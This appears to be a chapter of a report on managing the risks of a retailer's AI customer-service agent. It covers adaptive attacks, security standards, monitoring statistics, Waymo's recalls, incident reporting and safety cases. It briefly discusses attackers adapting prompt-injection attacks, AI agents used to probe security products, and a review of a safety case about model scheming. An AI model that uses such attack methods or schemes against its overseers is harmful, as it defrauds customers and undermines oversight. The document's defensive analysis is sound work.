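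The agent in that study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may well resist attacks better. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is more informative than either rate alone. If a supplier reports 99% protection against a public list of attacks, that result covers only those attacks, so the retailer should also ask how the product performed when testers could change them.

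AI also makes it easier for attackers to adapt. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers had several AI agents look for new techniques in security research, try malicious code against different security products and report the results. So the retailer's test results could go out of date even if nobody changes its agent.

### Combining safety and security

Engineers have to account for attackers even though they lack a failure rate for them. IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, grades protection by the strength of the attacker instead. Engineers divide a plant into zones with similar security needs, control the connections between them, and set a target level for each zone. The last column below applies the idea loosely to the retailer.

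| Security level | What the zone must withstand | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | An employee opens the wrong account |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills | A thief reuses a cover story found online |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and specialist skills | A fraud ring studies this agent for weeks |
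| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation | A foreign intelligence service wants one customer's address |

Safety integrity level 3 limits how often a function may fail. It is separate from security level 3, so a shut-off system can meet its failure target and still have a default password.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, also replaces probability with attack feasibility. Carmakers identify what an attacker could damage, rate the harm to road users, and rate how feasible each way of causing that harm is. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need.

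This changes the ranking of the retailer's worst hazard. On the risk matrix, disclosing an address to a violent former partner got the lowest likelihood score because it is rare. But an attacker needs only an old packing slip and a few minutes, so the attack is highly feasible as well as extremely severe and goes to the top of the list. Feasibility can also mislead, because hardly anyone wants to carry out many of the easy attacks. The retailer would do well to consider both likelihood and feasibility.

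William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. The analyst starts from the same losses and control diagram, but also asks how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action, for example by falsifying the feedback a controller receives. In the $150 gift card case, the address change was innocent, but a thief could arrange one deliberately and wait for the next refund. Requiring the customer to confirm the destination helps in both cases, and the retailer doesn't need to know how common such thieves are. However, STPA-Sec relies on analysts who understand attacks, and it doesn't rank the scenarios.

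#### When the two conflict

A security measure can create a safety problem. Suppose the retailer locks an account after five wrong codes. Five guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, so the lock protects well against guessing. But it also lets a former partner lock a customer out by deliberately entering wrong codes, perhaps on the day she needs to redirect a parcel. For industrial systems, IEC 62443 rules out such locks on accounts that operators need for essential functions. The retailer could block further guesses in the chat but let the customer prove her identity to an employee by phone.

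Software updates cause a more persistent conflict. Security teams want to install a patch quickly, partly because attackers can study it to learn what it fixes, but safety engineers have approved a particular version of the software. Under IEC 61508, they have to analyse how any change affects the safety function and repeat the affected tests. This may take weeks, and the change can require a new certificate. Waiting leaves the system with a known vulnerability, but if the patch is installed at once, the engineers no longer have evidence that the safety function works.

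Engineers can reduce the conflict by keeping the safety function on separate equipment, so that most patches don't affect it. They can also disconnect a vulnerable system from the network until they finish testing.

The retailer has no safety certificate that a patch could invalidate, but running its 400 test cases takes two weeks. If an urgent patch arrives for the software that connects the agent to customer accounts, the retailer could first run the 40 cases that matter most for identity and refunds, install the patch the next day, and keep address changes switched off until the remaining cases pass. It should agree on this procedure beforehand so that staff don't have to argue about it during an attack.

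#### Flaws without a patch

AI now finds software flaws faster than people fix them, so often no patch exists. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives figures from a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

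Some of the other flaws may be recent, minor or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger, so the count doesn't show that maintainers ignored them. But a maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Each company that uses the software then has to install the fix. If one of these flaws is in the retailer's help-desk software, the retailer may have to disconnect it from customer accounts for weeks while employees look up orders by hand.

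## Monitoring and learning from incidents

Tests and patches won't prevent every failure, so the retailer's agent will harm some customers after launch. The number harmed depends partly on how soon someone notices and whether that person can stop the agent.

### What the frameworks require after launch

In its guidance, the Federal Reserve describes two ways for banks to check their models. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened later. If a credit model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. If 50 do, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change, which can reveal a problem before any loan goes bad.

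Under the Measure function of NIST's AI framework, an organisation tracks how a system behaves in use and gives users and other affected people a way to report problems. Under Manage, it makes someone responsible for switching the system off if it stops performing as intended. The performance evaluation clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to decide what to measure and when, audit itself at planned intervals and have senior managers review the results. Both texts leave the choice of measures to the organisation. An ISO auditor might not object to a retailer that tracked only the agent's speed and cost per conversation, even though those measures would miss the stolen parcels.

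Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance after launch. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't say how to analyse the data. Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline for reporting them to the authorities is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would apply to it, even if a disclosed address led to a killing.

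### Drift in the inputs

The easiest thing to monitor is what goes into the system, because the company doesn't have to wait for an outcome. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of cases today with the mix when they tested the model:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in category i at the time of testing and aᵢ is the share now. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large shift that someone should investigate.

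Suppose the retailer sorts conversations into three types, and requests about addresses double:

| Type of request | Share when tested | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and other questions | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Refunds | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Addresses | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.04, well inside the "little change" band, although the most dangerous kind of request is now twice as common. The formula does not weight categories by how much harm they can do, so a December surge in harmless questions about late parcels could easily produce a higher score. The retailer should therefore set a separate alert on the share of conversations that involve an address.

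Measuring the mix of requests will not detect a thief with a more convincing cover story, because the thief's request still looks like an ordinary address change. To detect the theft, the retailer has to review what the agent did.

### How soon a sample finds harm

Complaints and repayments are useful outcome measures, but they may come late or not at all. A customer may take a week to report a missing parcel, and a customer whose address the agent disclosed may never find out. So the retailer also has staff read a sample of conversations.

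The agent handles about 6,700 conversations a day. Suppose its harmful errors rise from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 5 in 10,000, or about 3.3 a day, and staff review 500 random conversations a day. Their sample will contain an average of 0.25 errors a day (500 × 5/10,000), so the first will appear after about four days, by which time about 13 errors will have occurred.

Four days is the average wait, but one time in 20 it will take more than 12 days for the first error to come up in the review, by which time about 40 will have occurred. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they miss half, the average wait doubles. Reading more conversations would be expensive, because at two minutes each the review already takes almost 17 hours of staff time a day.

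The retailer can do much better by choosing what to read. Suppose a tenth of conversations involve a refund or an address, and these contain 80% of the harmful errors. Staff still read 500 conversations a day, but take 400 from this group and 100 from the rest:

| | 500 at random | 400 from refunds and addresses, 100 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first error | 4 days | 15 hours |
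| Harmful errors by then | 13 | 2 |
| Average wait for the first error outside refunds and addresses | 20 days | 90 days |

The last row shows the drawback of targeting. If the agent starts giving dangerous advice about a skin cream, the retailer will probably take months to notice from this sample. The retailer also can't calculate the overall error rate by dividing the errors found by the conversations read. Staff read 400 of about 667 conversations in the first group but 100 of 6,000 in the second, so each error they find in the first group represents about 1.7 errors, and each one in the second represents 60.

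### Why text is hard to score

A loan contract defines default, and the bank records the date when one occurs. The bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, but two employees will rarely disagree about whether it happened. A reply from the retailer's agent has no comparable outcome to check. The agent might describe the returns policy accurately but not mention that this customer's deadline is tomorrow. One reviewer could pass that reply and another could fail it, and nothing in the company's records would settle the disagreement.

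Reviewers can consistently answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the agent state an address before the customer entered the code?", and software can answer some of them for every conversation. These questions are less useful for judging whether advice was misleading. Using a second language model to score the replies costs little, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag one good conversation in 100, they will raise about five false alarms a day and find a real error every four days, or about 20 false alarms for each real error. Someone has to check the flags, and may get used to dismissing them.

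Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Software can detect many cloud service faults more easily than it can detect bad advice, so the retailer should probably expect to depend on people even more. Its customers need a way to report problems without going through the agent.

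### Thresholds and the authority to switch off

Finding one error doesn't prove that anything has changed. At the old rate of 1 in 10,000, the 500 random reviews a day would still turn up an error every 20 days or so. The retailer has to decide how many should trigger an alert:

| Errors found in ten days that trigger an alert | Chance of an alert at the old rate | Chance of an alert at five times the old rate |
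|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 46% |

If an alert only requires someone to spend an afternoon reviewing recent address changes, the retailer can tolerate many false alarms and should set the threshold at one. If an alert suspends the agent, a threshold of two or three may be more sensible. One confirmed disclosure to a violent former partner is enough to stop the agent reading out addresses, because more people would have to be harmed to provide statistical evidence.

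The retailer should write down these responses in advance, with the name of the person who carries them out. The head of customer service can suspend the agent, but she isn't at work on a Saturday night, so the supervisor on shift should be able to switch off address changes without asking anyone. Only the head of customer service should be able to switch them back on. This will cause some unnecessary interruptions, but a wrong decision to continue can do much more damage. The supervisor should also practise using the switch to make sure it still works before a fraud happens.

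### Defined operating limits

Safety engineers state the conditions under which they have shown a system to be safe, and keep the system within them. For driverless cars, these conditions are called the operational design domain and include road types, areas, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved a larger domain for the company's driverless taxis in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento.

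Operating limits are harder to define for a language model than for a car. A car can use a map to tell whether it is on a freeway, but software can't tell as reliably whether a conversation has turned into medical advice. Limits on the agent's tools are clearer. For instance, the retailer could allow address changes only on accounts whose phone number hasn't changed in the last 30 days, and the account system could enforce that.

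UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, adds safety performance indicators. Each one tests a particular claim in the argument that the system is safe. For example, the retailer might claim that its agent almost never tries to read out an address before the customer has entered the code, and set a limit of three attempts a week. The account system blocks these attempts, so no customer is harmed and an ordinary incident count would stay at zero. But if the system blocks 30 attempts a week, the claim is false and customers depend on a single safeguard. By tracking blocked attempts, the retailer learns this before that safeguard fails.

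Process plants have a further routine called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, materials or procedures, someone has to assess the effect on safety, approve the change and say how long it will last. Only a like-for-like replacement is exempt. Temporary changes need the same review as permanent ones. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, bypassed a damaged reactor with an improvised pipe. The pipe failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

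A retailer might also make a temporary change, such as raising the agent's refund limit to $500 for the week after Christmas to shorten the queues, then forget to reverse it. An expiry date on the change would prevent that. A new version of the language model isn't a like-for-like replacement, even when the provider calls it an improvement.

### Waymo's withdrawals from freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly narrowed its operating limits in 2026. Its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April (The Washington Times, 2026). The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*) and later restricted freeway driving in Phoenix.

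On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, and its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, according to The American Bazaar (2026). A recall of driverless cars can be a software update. Waymo began this one on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

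The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

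Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns traffic directed by hand at intersections, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

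Because Waymo had clear operating limits, it could stop driving on one kind of road and keep the rest of its service. A letter from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a similar earlier response to floods, in which Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy.

A limit can still be too narrow. In April Waymo restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix, where it had seen the problem, and a month later similar failures occurred in the Bay Area. With hindsight it should have paused freeway driving everywhere, though six events in one city may not have seemed reason enough. Because its cars share software, a closure that confuses one car can confuse several on the same day. The retailer's agent will likewise repeat a mistake in every similar conversation until someone stops it.

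The case also shows that fixes need monitoring. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall report on cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall's software update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Suppose the retailer's gift cards have been going to the wrong house about once a week. Even if a fix did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of three weeks without a case, so one week without a case is very weak evidence that the fix worked.

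Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV described them as recurring. Eleven incidents in 40 days could fit either description, depending on how many closures the cars passed correctly. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers show far fewer injury crashes, but they cover all its driving, so they don't show how often the cars fail at closures. The DMV has asked Waymo to prove, before the cars return to freeways, that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

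### Near misses and independent investigation

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. In aviation, events like these would count as near misses, and the industry has an unusually good system for learning from near misses.

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response.

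Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, though not for crimes or accidents. Without that protection, many people would have good reason to keep quiet about a mistake nobody else noticed.

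Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. The retailer can collect some near misses automatically, such as blocked attempts to read out an address. Others depend on employees reporting them. A reviewer who approves a fraudulent refund and realises the mistake a minute later may know why the request looked genuine, but won't volunteer this if the company counts errors in performance reviews.

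Accident investigation is similarly separate from punishment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or change a rule, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the company. The NTSB is already investigating at least one AI system, a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, but no equivalent body investigates failures of AI customer-service agents.

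The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* is based on a 2021 workshop about how to investigate cyber incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. One obstacle is that companies fear legal liability if they share what went wrong. Companies that deploy AI have the same worry, and they would often also need records from their model provider to investigate an incident.

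A retailer can at least avoid having the agent's owner investigate her own decisions. An independent investigator is also more likely to keep looking after finding the first plausible cause. In the gift card case, it is true that the agent changed the address, but an investigator who stopped there would have no obvious fix except a new instruction to the model. Asking why the agent changed the address reveals that it had no tool for one-off deliveries.

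### Reporting AI incidents

On 2 November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop about AI incidents. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Because these basic matters are still unsettled, a company that wants a finished procedure will have to write most of it itself.

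NIST's *AI Incident Management* workshop slides describe two planned strands of work. One will update cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Neither is likely to say much about smaller incidents such as stolen parcels.

In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents, but that each has a weak point. A security team might contain an ordinary intrusion by disconnecting part of the network, but to contain an agent it has to withdraw permissions. Investigators also need records made before the incident. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the retailer's logs should include the model version and settings for each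 conversation. Companies like Zenity have an interest in stressing what is new about agents, but an incident nobody can explain would cost the retailer much more than keeping these records.

Few companies have to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. The state laws apply to a few frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Most public knowledge of AI incidents therefore comes from databases that collect news stories and voluntary submissions.

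Incident databases differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm in its definition of an incident. If the customer's brother noticed the mistake and handed her the gift card unopened, the event could qualify for the AI Incident Database but not meet the OECD definition. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Waymo had either one incident or seven on 18 May, depending on the counting method.

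The incident databases over-represent events that attract attention and tend to miss slow or widespread harm. A robot taxi among traffic cones will make the news, but twenty stolen parcels a month probably won't. A company that uses a database to decide which risks to prioritize could therefore overlook its most common problem.

### Counts and rates

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often people report them, how much people use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the count will double too.

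One proposal is to start with a precise question that identifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. In its example, the people at risk are US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the harm is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 2024 entries described two cases, while the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries concerned individuals, so the other six accounted for nearly all of the 2025 cases. Calculating a rate from either entries or cases also requires an estimate of how many such support-seeking conversations took place.

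The measure of use has to match the harm. Suppose the retailer compares two months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel thefts | 20 | 30 |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Address changes | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Thefts per 10,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Thefts per 1,000 address changes | 5.0 | 6.8 |

Thefts at the retailer rose by half, and the theft rate among conversations in which a theft was possible rose by about a third. The rate across all conversations fell by a quarter, which a manager could present as progress, but it fell because the extra conversations were mostly questions about orders, which give nobody a chance to steal a parcel. Mengesha and colleagues would classify the retailer as "escalating" by the first rate and "mitigating" by the second. The first is the better guide to whether the identity check still works.

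Changes in the reporting rate can also mislead. If the retailer added a button for reporting missing parcels in March, the ten extra thefts may include some that customers wouldn't have reported before. The retailer can check by comparing the complaints with the carrier's delivery records for the same months. Outsiders can't do this, because they have neither the records nor the number of address changes. A company that submits an incident to a public database could make the entry far more useful by including how often the agent performed the same action without harm.

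## Independent review, audits and safety cases

Most of the evidence about the retailer's agent comes from the people who run it. They wrote the risk register, chose the 400 test cases and set the alerts, and they want the agent to succeed. So someone else should check their work, and that person needs to know what to accept as proof.

### Effective challenge and the three lines

The Federal Reserve calls a good check of this kind "effective challenge." Reviewers need the expertise to find mistakes, the independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. Few people have all three. A fraud analyst who reports to the head of customer service has the expertise but isn't independent of her. An outside consultant is independent but can't delay the launch, while the finance director can delay it but may not know what prompt injection is. The retailer could pair a fraud analyst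 from another department with a director who has agreed to act on the findings.

Under the guidance, a review's quality depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This helps smaller companies, which may have no separate validation department. But judging rigour takes an examiner much longer than checking an organisation chart to see whether a reviewer reports to the developer.

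Large companies usually arrange their checks in "three lines". The business unit runs the system and owns its risks, a risk function sets rules and challenges the business unit, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank's internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but generally doesn't repeat the validation. The retailer's auditor might therefore confirm, without trying the agent, that the risk manager reviewed it before launch.

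All three lines can miss the same hazard. If the customer service team leaves misdirected gift cards out of its register, a risk manager who reviews the register won't see that hazard, and the auditor will correctly report that the review took place. For top-tier systems, the retailer could have the risk manager list the hazards independently before reading the register.

Specialist reviewers can also miss risks that fall between their fields. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers whether an attacker could feed the robot a false sensor reading and make it move dangerously.

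### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification brings in a reviewer from outside the company. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems, including what auditors must know, how certifiers handle conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the special competence criteria to how new this certification market is.

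An initial audit normally has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the documents. At the retailer, the auditor might ask for:

- the agent's risk assessment and impact assessment;
- the reasons for leaving out any of the standard's 38 controls;
- the results of internal audits and senior managers' reviews;
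- proof that someone corrected the problems from the last audit.

The certifier returns for surveillance audits, can order special ones, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

The final draft of the standard, ISO (2025), bases the length of an audit on the number of people involved in the company's AI work, then adjusts it for other factors. If the retailer has five people running an agent that serves two million customers, its audit could start out shorter than that of a company where 50 data scientists forecast stock orders. The adjustments may correct some of this, but headcount is a poor measure of how many people an AI system can harm. The certificate's scope also matters to customers who rely on it, because the retailer might have certified its forecasting department and left out customer service.

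Even a thorough audit within the right scope covers only the management system, so the retailer could pass it with well-kept assessments that all missed the gift cards. ISO makes the same distinction in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, where it explains that a mark of conformity on an AI product requires a separate product scheme. That scheme can draw on the management certificate to avoid repeating tests. Only data on outcomes can show whether certified companies cause less harm.

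### A safety case for refunds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its main claim is what the company wants others to believe. The context states the conditions under which the claim should hold, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. A good case also includes counter-evidence, meaning anything that could make the claim false or the evidence irrelevant. Engineers call these doubts defeaters.

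The retailer can't prove a claim as broad as "The agent doesn't pay refunds to the wrong person." *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints, and the retailer needs the second kind. It could claim that no more than one refund in 10,000 goes to anyone except the person who paid for the order. The context would be the current model version and tools, and refunds of up to $200. At 10,000 refunds a month, this allows one mistake a month.

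| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card refunds reach the person who paid | The refund system always returns the money to the card used for the order | Code review; confirmations from the bank | An employee can type in a different card |
| Gift cards reach the person who paid | The system posts them to the address on the account, and holds any that follow an address change until the customer confirms the destination | Tests of the hold; calls to 100 recipients | The customer has moved without updating her account; someone else opens the envelope |
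| The language model can't get around these rules | The refund system rejects any command that names another destination | Thousands of forbidden commands sent directly to the refund system | A new tool gives the agent another way to pay |
| The evidence still applies | The retailer repeats its tests after every change | Change log; latest test results | The provider changes the model without notice |

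The identity check isn't in the table. If an impostor requests a card refund, the money goes back to the real customer, so a better check would make little difference to most refunds, although it is vital for protecting addresses.

Gift card delivery is the weakest step. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly refunds go out as gift cards. Even if every other refund is correct, the claim allows only one of those 500 to go astray. The retailer phoned 100 recipients, and all of them had received their cards. But by the 3/n rule, 100 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, or 15 lost gift cards a month. To support the claim, the retailer would need about 1,500 confirmed deliveries without a failure, which would take three months of calling every recipient.

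The retailer would do better to change the design. If the refund system credited the customer's shop account instead of posting a gift card, her brother would have no envelope to open. The claim would then depend on how well the retailer protects logins, and the retailer would have to add that step to the table.

The retailer could have written most of this before it bought the agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, written to inform a decision on whether to fund more work. The case argues that RobotCorp could make a safety case once it has built certain controls and the evidence has met its objectives, not that the agent is already safe. An early draft at the retailer would have shown that nobody had a way to find out who opened the gift cards.

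### Safety cases for machine learning

Several published methods help engineers build safety cases for systems that learn from data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and ends with a template for the matching part of the safety argument. Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage, for example if verification shows that the training data lacked pictures taken at night.

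The requirements stage turns a safety need into something a developer can test. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

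AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify. So the retailer could use AMLAS to argue that its model recognises refund requests, but not that gift cards reach the right house. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote AMLAS mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before release. A company that buys a language model can't carry out AMLAS's data and training stages itself, but it can still use the other stages.

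UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, covers the whole vehicle and everything that supports its safety. It requires a safety case made of claims, argument and evidence, and lists topics the case should address. It doesn't set pass or fail criteria for safety (The Robot Report, *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*), and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case.

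UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An assessment under UL 4600 is therefore a less independent test of the technical argument than outsiders might assume. The developer also doesn't have to publish the safety case.

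ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers further guidance. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a car poses no unreasonable risk. According to ISO (2024), it covers undesired behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" as well as by faults. An example of an output insufficiency is a camera system mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow when none of its parts have failed. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the guidance to an object detector, but doesn't address every requirement.

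### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The fleet's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished it only 18 months before the fire.

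In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption.

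In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, still lacked proper mitigation when officials signed it off. He also criticised military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors for checking the process instead of the substance. Witnesses had made the same complaint about audits after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999.

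An argument can assume its conclusion in less obvious ways. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects examples about small drones, such as the claim that a battery won't fail if it works correctly. Another example is the inference that a drone is safe because it has flown 100 times without trouble. The retailer would make the same mistake if it wrote that its agent is safe because no customer has complained about a disclosed address.

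Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them short and renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming safety. He also wanted the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The equivalent people at the retailer would be the call-centre and warehouse staff, who probably know that customers change their addresses to send presents.

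#### Independent assessors and counter-evidence

Defenders of safety cases also want independent assessors, but this alone is a weak answer to the Nimrod case, which already had one. BAE consulted QinetiQ, a separate company whose job was to give independent advice, and the hazard still went undetected. Part of the difficulty, according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is that outside reviewers usually join only occasionally, mostly near the end, when changing the system is expensive.

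*Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends searching for defeaters from the start and recording them in the case, along with the reasons for dismissing any of them. One technique is to write a counter-case, a full argument that the main claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares this to a trial, where the developer may argue as one-sidedly as a defence lawyer as long as someone argues the opposite just as hard.

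A recent review suggests that such a search can find real problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a published safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models. They found that Google DeepMind hadn't defined the "severe harm" that the case was meant to exclude, or made clear whether the "model" included its tools and memory. They also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

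Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because the reviewers had set their threshold for a severe loss at $1 billion. They also can't show how much the formal method contributed, since each of them first read the case and noted concerns without it. But undefined terms are a serious flaw regardless of how the reviewers found them.

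The review took about four months of one person's time, which is too much to spend on a refund agent. The retailer could instead ask someone from its fraud team to spend two days writing the case that refunds do reach the wrong people. That person should have access to the complaints and the refund system, or the case will be mostly guesses.

### Known hazards and the authority to act

A reviewer who finds a hazard may still fail to get anyone to fix it. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is common in disasters, which people tend to remember as freak accidents. In their account, someone in the organisation usually knew about the danger beforehand, but pressure to deliver, fragmented information or hostility to bad news prevented action, so better analysis wouldn't have helped much.

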